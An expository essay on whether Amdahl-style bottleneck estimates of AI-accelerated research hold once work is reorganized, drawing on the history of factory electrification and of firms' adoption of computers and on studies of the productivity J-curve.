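# Workflow reorganization and the productivity J-curve for new research tools

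## What a bottleneck estimate assumes about how work is organized

Economists and AI researchers have been trying to estimate how much faster research as a whole goes when AI makes some of its tasks several times faster. The usual method divides the time each task took before AI by the speedup on that task, then adds up the results. The tasks that remain slow limit the overall speedup, hence the name "bottleneck estimate". The method assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same way, but laboratories that use AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work with little human direction between steps) are already changing how they work. This raises the question of whether the estimate still holds once people rearrange the work and, if not, whether it is too low or too high.

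### Terms

Productivity is output relative to inputs. A laboratory that gets the same results from half the working hours has doubled its labor productivity. A general-purpose technology is one that is used in many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to make further inventions. Electric power and computers are the standard examples. A task share is the fraction of total working time that a task took before the new tool arrived. If a researcher spent 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, the task share of coding was one half.

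Task acceleration means that the same person does the same task in less time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organization METR, is a clean example. METR randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Anthropic model and asked them all to speed up a script that further trains a model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not measure the speedup over working without AI.

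Task elimination means that no person does the task any more, and it may also remove the task's hand-offs and waiting. The waiting can take much longer than the work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and notes that reviewers spend only about six hours per review in each round. A reviewer who works twice as fast would save about three hours per round, while a journal that dropped peer review would save the 17 weeks but lose whatever the reviewers catch.

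Researcher uplift describes AI's effect on work as a whole. It is the factor by which people would have to work faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes this from three other quantities also called uplift: how many times larger the staff would have to be, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of the work AI does. The differences are large. An AI system that does 90% of the work may provide far less than a tenfold uplift, because people still spend time learning enough to direct it. A survey by METR (2026) also distinguishes the speed of work from its value to the worker, the team or its leadership.

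Research speedup is the factor by which overall research progress accelerates, accounting for computing power and other inputs. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas and faster researchers do not make the computers faster. The Redwood Research post's guess is that the pace of progress in AI algorithms and similar research is proportional to labor speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a fourfold uplift would then make that research go about 2.15 times faster. The labor exponent could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, according to the post.

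Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend heavily on how they treat computing power, as an exchange in November 2026 showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, answered that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that AI's share falls below half once that purchase is counted. The pace of software progress is itself hard to pin down. Epoch AI, a research group, describes this progress as a fall in the computing work needed to train a model to a given capability. Its newsletter's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

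### Amdahl's formula

The standard formula for bottlenecks comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s, some designers hoped to build much faster machines by joining many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, noted that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went to "housekeeping", or moving and managing data. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A single-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but probably could not cut it to a third of its original level. On those figures, overhead alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors were used.

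Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument out in the form that people now use, in order to object to it. Applied to research, with p for the task share and s for the speedup on that task, it reads:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the old work now takes, as a fraction of what it took before. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and AI makes coding eight times faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5 and the other 20 stay the same, so the old week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of 40/22.5, or about 1.78. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.

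| Task share (p) | Task 2 times faster | Task 8 times faster | Task instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 5.93 | 20 |

Both numbers in the example have some basis. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses one half for coding's share of AI research because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable. The eightfold coding speedup matches a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though that figure measures the amount of code produced, not the speed of producing it. The resulting 1.78 is the uplift to researchers. With computing power held constant, the Redwood Research exponents convert it to a speedup of about 1.37 in the research itself.

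Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes the formula as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, an average in which the slowest parts count most. Jones, an economist, supports it with an example from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take a lifetime and a computer does it in a minute, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, because something else was holding it back. The same reasoning limits very large forecasts. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of a well-known forecast of very fast AI progress, the critic imagines 200 activities in AI research, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gives no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays as slow as before, and research can go at most 100 times faster.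 One reply was that an AI that does those ten activities no better than a person might still do them thirty times faster. The arithmetic is sound, but people disagree about whether any task really stays at its old speed.

### What the formula holds fixed

Gustafson objected to the assumption in Amdahl's law that the size of the problem stays fixed. He thought that outside academic exercises people almost never run a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three programs whose sequential part was 0.4 to 0.8% of the running time. On a machine with 1,024 processors, the law limits such programs to a speedup of between roughly 110 and 200, but the group reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. The law's arithmetic was still correct, but the engineers had given the larger machine larger problems, with finer grids and more time steps.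 The sequential part hardly grew, while the rest grew with the machine.

The lesson applies only partly to research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work with AI agents, treating whatever is new enough to need human thought as the sequential part. In its version of Gustafson's argument, agents let people take on more routine problems in the same time. A laboratory could run ten variants of an experiment where it used to run one, but counting processors can't establish whether ten variants are worth ten times as much.

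A static bottleneck estimate is a forecast that applies task-level speedups to fixed, current task shares. Hebenstreit and colleagues made one for a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for cells or animals to grow. They estimate that the project would take 19.5 months if the mental and laboratory work were twice as fast. If mental work were 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, and the share spent waiting would rise from 8% to 83%. They considered only research methods now in use and left out changes such as replacing biological experiments with simulations, because those are hard to predict. That choice is defensible, but it excludes the one change that could remove the three months of waiting.

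The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same before and after. Suppose the researcher in the example also finds that five weekly hours of hand-offs and status meetings are no longer needed now that an agent does the coding. The old output then takes 17.5 hours, and the speedup is 2.29, above the ceiling of 2, which was calculated for the old list. New tasks can instead make the estimate too high. Kwa gives examples of code that colleagues at METR would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies within a project. Such code is quick to produce but worth little, so putting the speedup measured on it into the formula gives too high an answer. The formula also ignores how well people spend their hours. The forecasters behind AI 2027 argued that an AI that only chose better experiments, without speeding up running them, could still more than double the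 pace of research. Their critic replied that research has many activities and good choices cannot make up for all of them.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between accelerated and other work as one of the formula's assumptions. When coding takes less time, researchers may do more of it for each hour of other work, and if the extra code is useful, the estimate will be too low. In Jones's model, a laboratory can move its budget between tasks. If infinitely capable machines take over tasks that make up a third of spending, the rate of progress rises to 2.25 times its original level under typical bottlenecks, compared with at most 1.5 times under Amdahl's formula with the same share. There is some evidence that the proportions do change. Kwa points out that if coding and other work had to stay in strict proportion, code output at Anthropic could at most have doubled, but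 it rose eightfold. Either the mix of work changed or a line of code now counts for less, and Kwa thinks the second is plausibly part of the explanation.

Adding up task times assumes that each step begins when the last one ends. If agents let a team run steps side by side, or remove the wait between one person's step and the next, projects will finish sooner than the sum implies. If agents produce work faster than the next person can take it up, the work will sit in a queue, and a forecast based only on working hours will predict too early a finish date. Forecasters cannot tell from today's timesheets which of these will happen. METR (2026) instead ran a two-hour exercise to see what workflows and bottlenecks would emerge when three of its researchers worked on their current priorities while pretending to have AI that could handle tasks of about 200 human hours.

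A bottleneck estimate assumes that the amount of checking stays the same. People check their own work as they go, and much of that checking is counted in the task share without being separately visible. An agent delivers finished work, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. If reading and testing the agent's code takes the researcher five extra hours a week, the old output needs 27.5 hours and the speedup drops from 1.78 to 1.45. If automatic tests replace review that people used to do by hand, the estimate would instead understate the speedup.

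The formula compares two settled states and assumes that moving between them takes no time or effort. This assumption biases estimates of early gains upward, since the work of changing over can only reduce them. All eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration, and six of them called it major or crucial. For a while, changing over can also take more time than the AI saves. If the researcher in the example spends 20 hours a week for some months rebuilding data pipelines, writing instructions for agents and learning to use them, the old week's output takes 42.5 hours, and productivity is lower than before the AI arrived.

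### The productivity J-curve

Economists have seen productivity follow a J-curve with earlier technologies: productivity, measured or real, dips or lags after organizations adopt a new technology and later rises above its old path. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the plant unchanged gained little. The larger gains came after they rebuilt the plant around electric power. Firms that bought computers often had a similar wait. Such cases are the main historical reason to doubt an estimate that holds the workflow fixed, though they do not guarantee that productivity will rise, since a firm can spend money on the wrong reorganization. An engineer who used the task shares of a steam-powered factory to estimate the savings from cheaper power would probably have overestimated the gains in the first years and greatly underestimated the later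 ones.

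## How factories were rebuilt around electric motors

American factories replaced steam engines with electric motors between about 1880 and 1930, and economists often use this change to explain the productivity J-curve. The economist Paul David made the example well known in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, in which he compared the slow payoffs from electricity and computers. According to History News Network's account of his argument, people could buy light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. This was partly because of how factories used their first motors. Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the time to trace the changes inside factories in *From Shafts to Wires*.

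### Steam engines, line shafts and belts

In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal rods called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. More belts took power to the floors above through holes in the ceilings. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant workers carried half-finished goods back and forth across the building.

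The whole network turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were in use. According to estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft or the engine broke, work could stop in a whole room or the whole factory. Machine operators also had to fill the oilers every day and shorten the belts as they stretched, and a large plant could have thousands of oilers.

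### One motor for many machines

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Many early users had a motor turn the old line shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, two motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced, drove the looms, one powering 1,200 and the other 500. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Replacing only the engine made sense for many owners, who already had working shafts and knew their faults. Electricity was usually cheaper than a small, inefficient steam engine, but steam remained cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power.

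In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. This arrangement, called "group drive", typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, mainly because a shop with no work could switch off its motor. A breakdown now stopped only one group of machines. Floors no longer needed holes for belts, so fires spread less easily and many owners paid less for insurance. Owners could also build factories in new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put up a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very hard to supply by belt from a central shaft. But each shop still had a shaft and belts overhead, so machines stood where the shaft allowed, and in most places the belts left no room for a crane.

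### A motor on each machine

With "unit drive", every machine had its own motor and the line shafts disappeared. Under group drive, the machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once, so the motor only had to meet their average demand plus a margin. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, and the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, though owners saved on power for idle shafts and labor to tend belts.

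Cheaper power could not have justified much rebuilding. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so a 25% saving in energy cut total cost by less than 1%. Driving the machinery, including equipment and upkeep, probably accounted for about 5% of total cost, so by the bottleneck formula even free power could have saved no more than that.

Manufacturers reported much larger gains. F. B. Crocker, a professor who summarized their reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify and to report the results, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

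The larger gains came from the building and its layout. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wages, so a better layout could save far more than a cheaper power supply. Overhead cranes could now reach any part of the plant. This mattered because getting heavy work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it, as one engineer pointed out in 1895. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

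David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories could be single-storey and lighter because the walls no longer had to hold up shafting. Managers could stop one section for repairs or alterations while the rest kept running, and they could extend a plant without rehanging its shafts. Machines also ran at a steadier speed than they had on slipping belts, which improved the amount and quality of the work.

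### The surge of the 1920s

The table gives Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

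Between 1919 and 1929, factories raised output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of labor and 8% more capital. David and Wright measure the change using total factor productivity, or output relative to all measured inputs combined. In manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause more than to separate inventions in a few industries. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise most in the industries that had electrified most.

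The table does not show a clear J-curve. Output per hour grew slowly and then quickly, without ever falling. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 before it recovered, but electricity cannot explain the whole fall, because the index had already dropped to 70 by 1899, when motors provided less than 5% of the power.

The labor market also changed in the 1920s. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of this change and electrification. Better management may also have contributed. Devine's longer 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's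 argument that large firms run by salaried managers were becoming much better at coordinating the flow of goods. Ford, for example, expanded into mining, glassmaking and rail freight in the early 1920s and cut the time from ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Much of that gain probably had little to do with how the machines were powered.

According to Damron, Paul David and later economists estimated that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the claim that productivity growth across the economy came mainly from electricity's indirect effects. They divided the economy into 38 sectors and found that growth came from a wide range of them, at times including construction, farming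 and food.

British manufacturing followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. David and Wright report that its total factor productivity grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group, as it did in nearly all American ones. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American factories did. Japan, where the age of steam was much shorter, also caught up quickly, and from the mid-1920s its factories electrified at much the same pace as those in the United States.

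Countries that electrified later could copy American designs, so they adopted electricity faster, but they did not necessarily gain as much from it. British productivity growth stayed far below the American rate of the 1920s, and David and Wright suspect that the supply of suitable workers was one reason. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

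### Why the gains took so long

Factory owners took decades to buy electric motors, and many who did took even longer to rebuild their factories. The two delays had partly different causes.

The price and supply of power mainly delayed the purchase of motors. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built larger power stations and connected their networks, and after about 1914 to 1917 their rates fell substantially in real terms. By 1919 factories were buying electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. Location also mattered in North Carolina, where Damron found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, while those 30 to 70 kilometers away were no more likely to do so than those farther away.

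Old plants that were still profitable delayed both steps. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it, and if he bought motors, he often added them to the existing equipment. Existing plants had also slowed the earlier change from water power to steam, even though steam engines turned the same kind of shafts and required little change to the layout. Economists whom Damron cites attribute that delay to switching costs and money already sunk in water power. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that reorganization was difficult.

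The rebuilding was slow mostly because factories lacked suitable machine designs and expertise. Devine recounts that in 1901 machine tools generally weren't designed to have a motor attached directly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for motors, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. They suited unit drive better once factories had more specialized machines that ran within a narrow range of speeds. Owners also needed people who could plan the change. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide the engineering and installation for free. Some factories never made the change. A shoe factory in Maine, for example, used electric motors to turn line shafts until 1962.

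Historians know much more about when factories bought motors than about when they reorganized. The census counted the horsepower of motors, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed power inside the building. Devine inferred from debates among engineers, changes in machine design and the growth of the utilities that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. The delay in redesign, which matters most to the comparison with AI, is the least directly measured part of this history.

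### Evidence from mills and counties

Damron tested the account with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. Because the study followed the same mills over time, lasting differences in management quality cannot explain the gain. Electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this accounted for little of the improvement. They were no more likely to run night shifts, and they did not clearly make more valuable cloth. Damron concludes that the mills must have gained by rearranging their machines.

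The comparison closest to David's argument is between mills that used only electricity and mills that combined it with steam or water. The all-electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity. The partly electrified mills produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that adding motors to an old plant achieved little. But these were different mills, and better managers may have been more likely to electrify completely. The records also list sources of power but not layout, so some all-electric mills may still have had line shafts.

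New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, as David's account would predict. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. By 1929 purchased electricity provided 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

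Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, question whether electrification took decades to raise productivity. They compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and farther away. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the power-intensive industries should have gained most, relative to the others, in counties near the plants. By 1900, being within 70 kilometers of a plant had raised labor productivity in a power-intensive industry by 4% relative to one that needed little power. The difference was about 11% by 1920 and stayed near that level until 1940. When they compared industries without regard to location, as earlier economists had mostly done, the gains appeared only in 1930.

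Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity, not the need to reorganize. One of their examples is a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which began running on electric motors in 1894. The motors were reportedly at least six times more powerful than any General Electric had built before. So at least one firm could get new motor designs quickly when it had power nearby and a good reason to want them.

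This is good evidence that not every factory needed decades to adjust, but it does not show that reorganization was unimportant. Fiszbein and colleagues found that, within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider variety of jobs, so these industries reorganized quickly. The data also combine all the factories in an industry and county, so part of the gain may have come from new factories designed for electric motors, while the old ones changed little. The date of 1900 is less certain than the overall gain, because the main measure of access uses a map of hydroelectric plants from 1912. With a list of plants from 1900 instead, the results are much noisier, though the gain by 1920 remains.

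If expensive power caused most of the delay in factories, electrification is a poor guide to how long an AI laboratory will take to benefit from agents it can already use at scale. But if the delay arose mainly because firms had to learn how to organize the work, laboratories will face a delay too, even with cheap access to agents.

French cotton spinning is a clearer case of that kind of learning. In the early nineteenth century, machines moved spinning out of people's homes and into factories. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) found that the first mechanized mills varied widely in productivity, and many did badly. Later growth came largely from the disappearance of the least productive mills, while new entrants used better ways of organizing production. The paper did not find this pattern in industries that could adopt new technology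 without reorganizing. The French evidence supports David's view that organizing work around a new technology takes trial and error, though much of the improvement came from new firms replacing badly organized ones.

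## How computers paid off alongside organizational change

Economists know more about how firms adapted to computers than about how factories adapted to motors, because they could ask managers how their firms organized work. Their research started from a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Dedrick and colleagues (2003), the first studies, in the 1980s, found no connection between spending on information technology and productivity in firms, industries or the economy as a whole.

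From 1973 to 1995, American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year, even though the price of computers of the same quality fell by at least 20% a year and firms were buying many more of them. This became known as the Solow paradox. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites estimates that American growth then sped up, from 1.3% a year between 1980 and 1995 to 2.2% between 1995 and 2006. Over the same periods, growth in Europe slowed from 2.3% to 1.4%. The American surge faded after about 2005, when computer prices stopped falling so quickly.

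The productivity paradox arose partly because computers were a small share of what firms spent. In large American firms around 1990, they cost the equivalent of about 1% of value added. If they earned the same return as other investments, a firm that doubled its computers would raise its output by about 0.7%, which is hard to see in national statistics. Poor measurement also hid some gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in a draft of *Computing Productivity*, describe a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its inventory and then changed how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by over 9% a quarter. The stock of each product fell sharply, but the wholesaler also began to carry more products, so total inventory barely changed and didn't reflect most of the gain.

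Paul David argued that the productivity gains from computers were delayed because firms had bought them but had not yet changed their work to suit them, much as factory owners had once used electric motors to turn the old line shafts.

### When two changes are complements

Two changes are complements when each raises the return to the other. Suppose a firm can buy a new computer system, hand decisions to trained teams, do both or do neither. The invented figures below show the change in its yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with doing neither.

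| | Old organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| **Old computers** | 0 | −2 |
| **New computers** | −1 | 4 |

The new computers lose $1 million with the old organization but add $6 million with the new one, raising profit from −$2 million to $4 million. Reorganizing loses $2 million without the new computers and adds $5 million with them. Two changes are complements if making both adds more than the sum of their separate effects. Here, making both adds $4 million, while the separate effects sum to −$3 million. Changes can be complements even if each is profitable alone. If each earned $1 million by itself, the joint gain of $4 million would still exceed their $2 million sum.

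When each change loses money on its own, as in the table, a firm can easily get stuck. A manager who makes one change at a time will see profit fall after the first, whichever it is, and may undo it. A trial that gives workers the new computers and keeps everything else the same will correctly show a loss of $1 million, but it won't show the $4 million that the firm could earn by making both changes.

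Bloom and colleagues take an example from an earlier study of American banks in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers. Personal computers let staff on the bank floor sell mortgages, loans and insurance, which had mostly been the branch manager's job, and let regional managers monitor branches from a distance. Banks cut branch management heavily and redesigned many of the remaining jobs. Smaller changes could matter too. Early billing software sometimes sent customers bills for $0.00, a mistake few clerks would have made. Instead of waiting for better software, a firm could let a clerk override the computer.

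### Computers, skills and teams

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that computers, reorganized workplaces and new products or services were complements in large American firms. In 1995 and 1996 they surveyed senior human resources managers at about 400 firms, asking how skilled the workers were, how much the firm used teams, and whether workers decided the pace and method of their own work. They then matched the answers to records of each firm's computers from 1987 to 1994. An earlier version of the paper, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), describes the method in detail.

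Firms with more computers than others in their industry also tended to have more educated workers and to leave more decisions to them. Rich or well-run firms might simply have more of everything, so economists also compared output. They split the firms at the median by how many computers they had, and again by how skilled their workers were. Firms high on both produced over 4% more than firms low on both, given the same labor and capital. Firms high on only one produced less than firms low on both. If good managers or spare cash explained the whole pattern, firms high on only one should have fallen between the other two groups.

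The economists found the same kind of loss at firms that used teams without skilled workers, or had skilled workers but kept decisions at the top. By contrast, firms with only computers or only teams did slightly better than firms with neither, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain from computers was larger where firms used teams more, so the two look like complements, but there is no sign that firms lost money by buying computers without reorganizing.

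The study only partly rules out the possibility that better firms buy more computers. The economists surveyed each firm once, at the end of the period, so they could not tell whether a firm reorganized before its productivity rose. They acknowledge that something else might have raised the return to both computers and skills in the same firms. The firms also chose their own combinations of computers and skills. Among firms with many computers, those with skilled workers outnumbered those with less skilled workers by more than two to one, and the firms in the smaller group may have had other problems.

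No single form of organization suits computers everywhere. Mahr and Kretschmer (2010) argue that computers can also complement centralized decisions, depending on how a company learns. Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011), in *The Extroverted Firm*, used data on 253 firms to test whether computers pay off more when a company is good at noticing and responding to changes outside it. Even a company that knows roughly what to do may struggle with the details. One manufacturer that moved to computer-based production found that dozens of changes depended on one another, and it made several mistakes and reversals. When the new system finally ran smoothly, the company painted its factory windows black to keep competitors from copying it.

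### Gains that grow over several years

If firms need time to reorganize, the gains from computers should be larger over longer periods. The published version of *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) tests this with data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. For each firm, the economists calculated how much output had grown beyond what extra labor and other capital would explain. They compared this with the growth in the firm's computers over periods of one to seven years. Computers earned about a normal return over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

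In one set of estimates from the 2000 draft, a 1% increase in computers went with 0.009% more output over one year and 0.044% more over seven. At those rates, doubling a firm's computers would raise output by about 0.6% over one year and 3.1% over seven. Both gains are modest because computers were a small part of what firms spent. A forecast of the seven-year gain based on the one-year figure would have been too low by a factor of about five.

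The study looks at growth within each firm, so the results are not distorted if some firms were always better run than others, but they could be if a firm's management improved during those years. A firm might also buy computers because its sales were rising, which would make computers appear to cause growth that they did not. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used only the part of computer investment that they could predict from other facts, such as energy prices and whether a firm had already connected its personal computers to a network. They call these predictors "clearly less than ideal", and a firm with a modern network may well be better run in other ways.

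With this correction, the estimates for one to three years rose while those for longer periods stayed about the same, which narrowed the gap. In another version of the analysis, the gains still grew with time, but mostly within the first three years. One possible reason is that errors in counting computers hide more of the computers' effect over short periods. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore come from measurement error rather than delay.

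Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that the return to research and development spending did not grow over longer periods, although it should have if the pattern simply reflected innovative firms doing well. They conclude that the extra gains came from organizational changes that took several years. The growth figures cannot confirm this, because workers slowly learning to use new software would produce a similar delay.

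### American-owned businesses in Europe

Bloom and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a company's management from the effect of the country it operates in. European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices, and productivity growth in Europe's computer-making industries sped up much as it did in America's. But the United States pulled far ahead in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale. If American management was the reason, American companies' European branches should have benefited as well.

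In the economists' model, output is proportional to

C^(α + σO)

when other inputs stay the same. C is the firm's computer capital, O measures its management and organization, α is the effect of computers when O is zero, and σ is the strength of the complementarity. If σ is above zero, the same percentage increase in computers raises output more in a firm with a higher O.

The economists first applied the model to over 11,000 British establishments outside finance between 1995 and 2003. American companies owned about 8% of the establishments and other multinationals owned 31%. The data did not include O, so the economists used American ownership as a stand-in. American-owned establishments got more output from their computers than establishments owned by other multinationals did, particularly in the industries behind the American surge. They did not get significantly more from their labor,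 materials or other capital, so American companies were not simply better at using every input.

The economists looked at establishments that changed hands to check whether American companies had bought businesses that already used computers well. Before the takeovers, establishments later bought by American companies got no more from their computers than those later bought by other multinationals, but afterwards they got more. Of the three studies, this one deals best with the problem of better firms buying more computers, though takeovers are not random. American buyers may have been good at spotting businesses that were about to improve, or they may have brought better software as well as new managers.

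Bloom and colleagues surveyed firms in seven European countries on how they hired, promoted, paid and dismissed people, to find out what the Americans did differently. American firms scored higher, mainly because they were quicker to reward good performers and remove poor ones. These scores accounted for most of their advantage with computers. The economists argue that such practices help because computers raise productivity only if employees change how they work, which requires room to experiment. But they did not directly observe whether firms had redesigned their work.

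### Evidence against the reorganization account

Economist Robert Gordon, whose 1999 paper Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, argued that productivity had grown enormously in the industries that made computers but showed little sign of extra growth in those that used them. Firms that used computers could still have raised output per hour, because cheaper computers let them give each worker more equipment. On this view, they did not need to reorganize to do so, and growth in output per hour would slow when computer prices stopped falling so fast, which is roughly what happened.

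The comparison with Europe counts against the strongest version of this argument, since Europe's computer makers did well but its heavy computer users did not. It does not refute the argument, because American firms also had considerably more computer capital per hour worked. The British results are more convincing on this point because they account for how many computers each establishment had.

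Studies of whole industries disagree about where the gains were. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports clear gains in manufacturing but no clear evidence of similar gains in services, where firms had bought most of the computers. The article suggests that the evidence is lacking because the output of services is hard to measure. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues cast doubt on the manufacturing gains too. Outside the industries that made computers, they found limited signs of faster productivity growth in the industries that used computers most, and none after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output had fallen relative to other industries and employment had fallen even more. This is hard to reconcile with the reorganization account, because firms that become much more productive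 usually cut prices or improve their products, and so sell more.

An industry average can hide large gains at a few well-organized firms, especially if others lost money by buying computers and changing nothing else. But if such gains were common, they should eventually raise the average as the better firms grew. How common they were is uncertain, because the two American firm studies covered very large companies, and *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* notes that most of the other supporting evidence came from case studies until economists began to use surveys.

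### How much reorganization explains

The firm studies give good reason to think that the return on computers depended on a company's workers and management, but they are much weaker evidence that reorganization caused the national productivity surge. Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude in *Beyond Computation* that computers were raising productivity in firms well before the national figures improved, so the surge cannot have started when firms first learned to use them.

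Forecasts based on the reorganization account had mixed success. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs that a period of faster productivity growth was coming, and for a few years they were right. The Chicago Fed (2003), a regional branch of the US central bank, also drew the comparison with electric power. It reasoned that relatively strong growth could continue for an extended period because firms were still learning and reorganizing. Productivity growth slowed about two years later. Economists could see that firms had more reorganizing to do, but they could not tell from this how much it would be worth or how long it would take.

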